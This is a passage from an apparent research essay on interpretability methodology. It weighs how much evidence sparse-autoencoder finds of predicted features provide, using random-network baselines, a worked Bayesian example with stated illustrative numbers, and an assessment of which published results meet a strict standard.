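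In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each latent's vector had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine of at least 0.8). The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts. This is a reason to be wary of starting a latent at the predicted vector and letting training adjust it, because training might well produce an interpretable latent near the slot, wherever the slot was.

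An SAE could find a latent for "Thursday" even in an untrained language model, because the model gives every token its own random vector. But there would be no reason for that latent to lie between Wednesday and Friday on a circle. For gap predictions, the existence of an interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence for a rule, but its position can be strong evidence.

This baseline matters most for the curve detectors. As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the activations of any network like InceptionV1 change gradually and return to where they started, even with random weights. An SAE trained on an untrained copy of InceptionV1 might therefore also have latents for curves at many angles. Gorton did not report this comparison.

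*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other baselines, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotating the whole space would not help here, because it preserves every angle and parallelogram. A geometric rule needs a baseline that breaks the arrangement, such as fitting the rule to the same items in shuffled order.

### How much a find should count

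Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a find should change someone's confidence in a rule. If *R* means that the rule is right and *F* that the search finds a match, then

$$\frac{P(R\mid F)}{P(\text{not }R\mid F)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(F\mid R)}{P(F\mid \text{not }R)}$$

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a researcher thinks a rule has a 20% chance of being correct, and that a correct rule produces a find 80% of the time. With a loose definition of a match, a wrong rule also produces a find 30% of the time. A strict baseline reduces that rate to 5%.

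| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| A find multiplies the odds by | 2.7 | 16 |
| Chance that the rule is right after a find | 40% | 80% |
| Chance after a failed search | 7% | 5% |
| Chance after at least one find in five attempts | 23% | 52% |

The last row shows how unreported failures weaken the evidence. Suppose the researcher tries five slots, counts any find as a success and doesn't mention the rest. If the attempts are independent, a wrong rule produces at least one find 83% of the time under the loose definition, so a find is almost no evidence for the rule. Even under the strict definition, a find leaves the rule only about as likely to be right as wrong.

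To get the 5%, the researcher could run the same search on several hundred vectors built from unrelated latents, then set the required similarity so that only 5% of them have a match. These vectors should be built the same way as the real predictions, or the baseline would miss the matches that come from resemblance to *c*.

The 80% may be too high. The list of frequencies modulo 113 is correct, but only 7% of its slots were full. With 7% instead, a strict find would multiply the odds by only 1.4, and a failed search would barely change them.

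An SAE can also miss features that exist. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, failing to find a predicted feature in it may be only weak evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

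### Which cases meet a strict standard

Predicted slots failed most of the strictest tests. Gupta and colleagues compared steering along the weekday ring with an equally large move in a random direction, and neither noticeably changed the predicted hour. In another strict test, the prediction that Llama adds days and months in cycles of 7 and 12 was made before the search, and Feucht and colleagues searched without assuming any cycle.

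Among the successes, the one that comes closest to a predicted feature turning up is the remainder after division by 3, which became readable when Fu and colleagues switched to base 15. Probes for other remainders gave a clear baseline. But the rule failed in base 16, and the researchers looked for the remainder with a probe trained to find it.

The curve detectors meet a different part of the standard, because *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) described the gaps four years before Gorton's search. But the prediction was vague and there was no baseline, so the result is only modest evidence that a gap can predict a separate feature.

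The tests on function vectors and on words and roles show that their rules can locate a known item. These tests had proper comparisons, and the rules made specific predictions that could have failed. The weekday circle, the number helix and the crystals are weaker as predictions, because researchers found each pattern in the same items they then used to illustrate it.

The doubling of frequencies also hasn't been properly tested yet. Doubles appear almost three times as often as expected by chance, but the pattern comes from the same published lists used to count them. A proper test would need only a few new networks, with researchers writing down the predicted doubles before looking at the rest of the frequencies.
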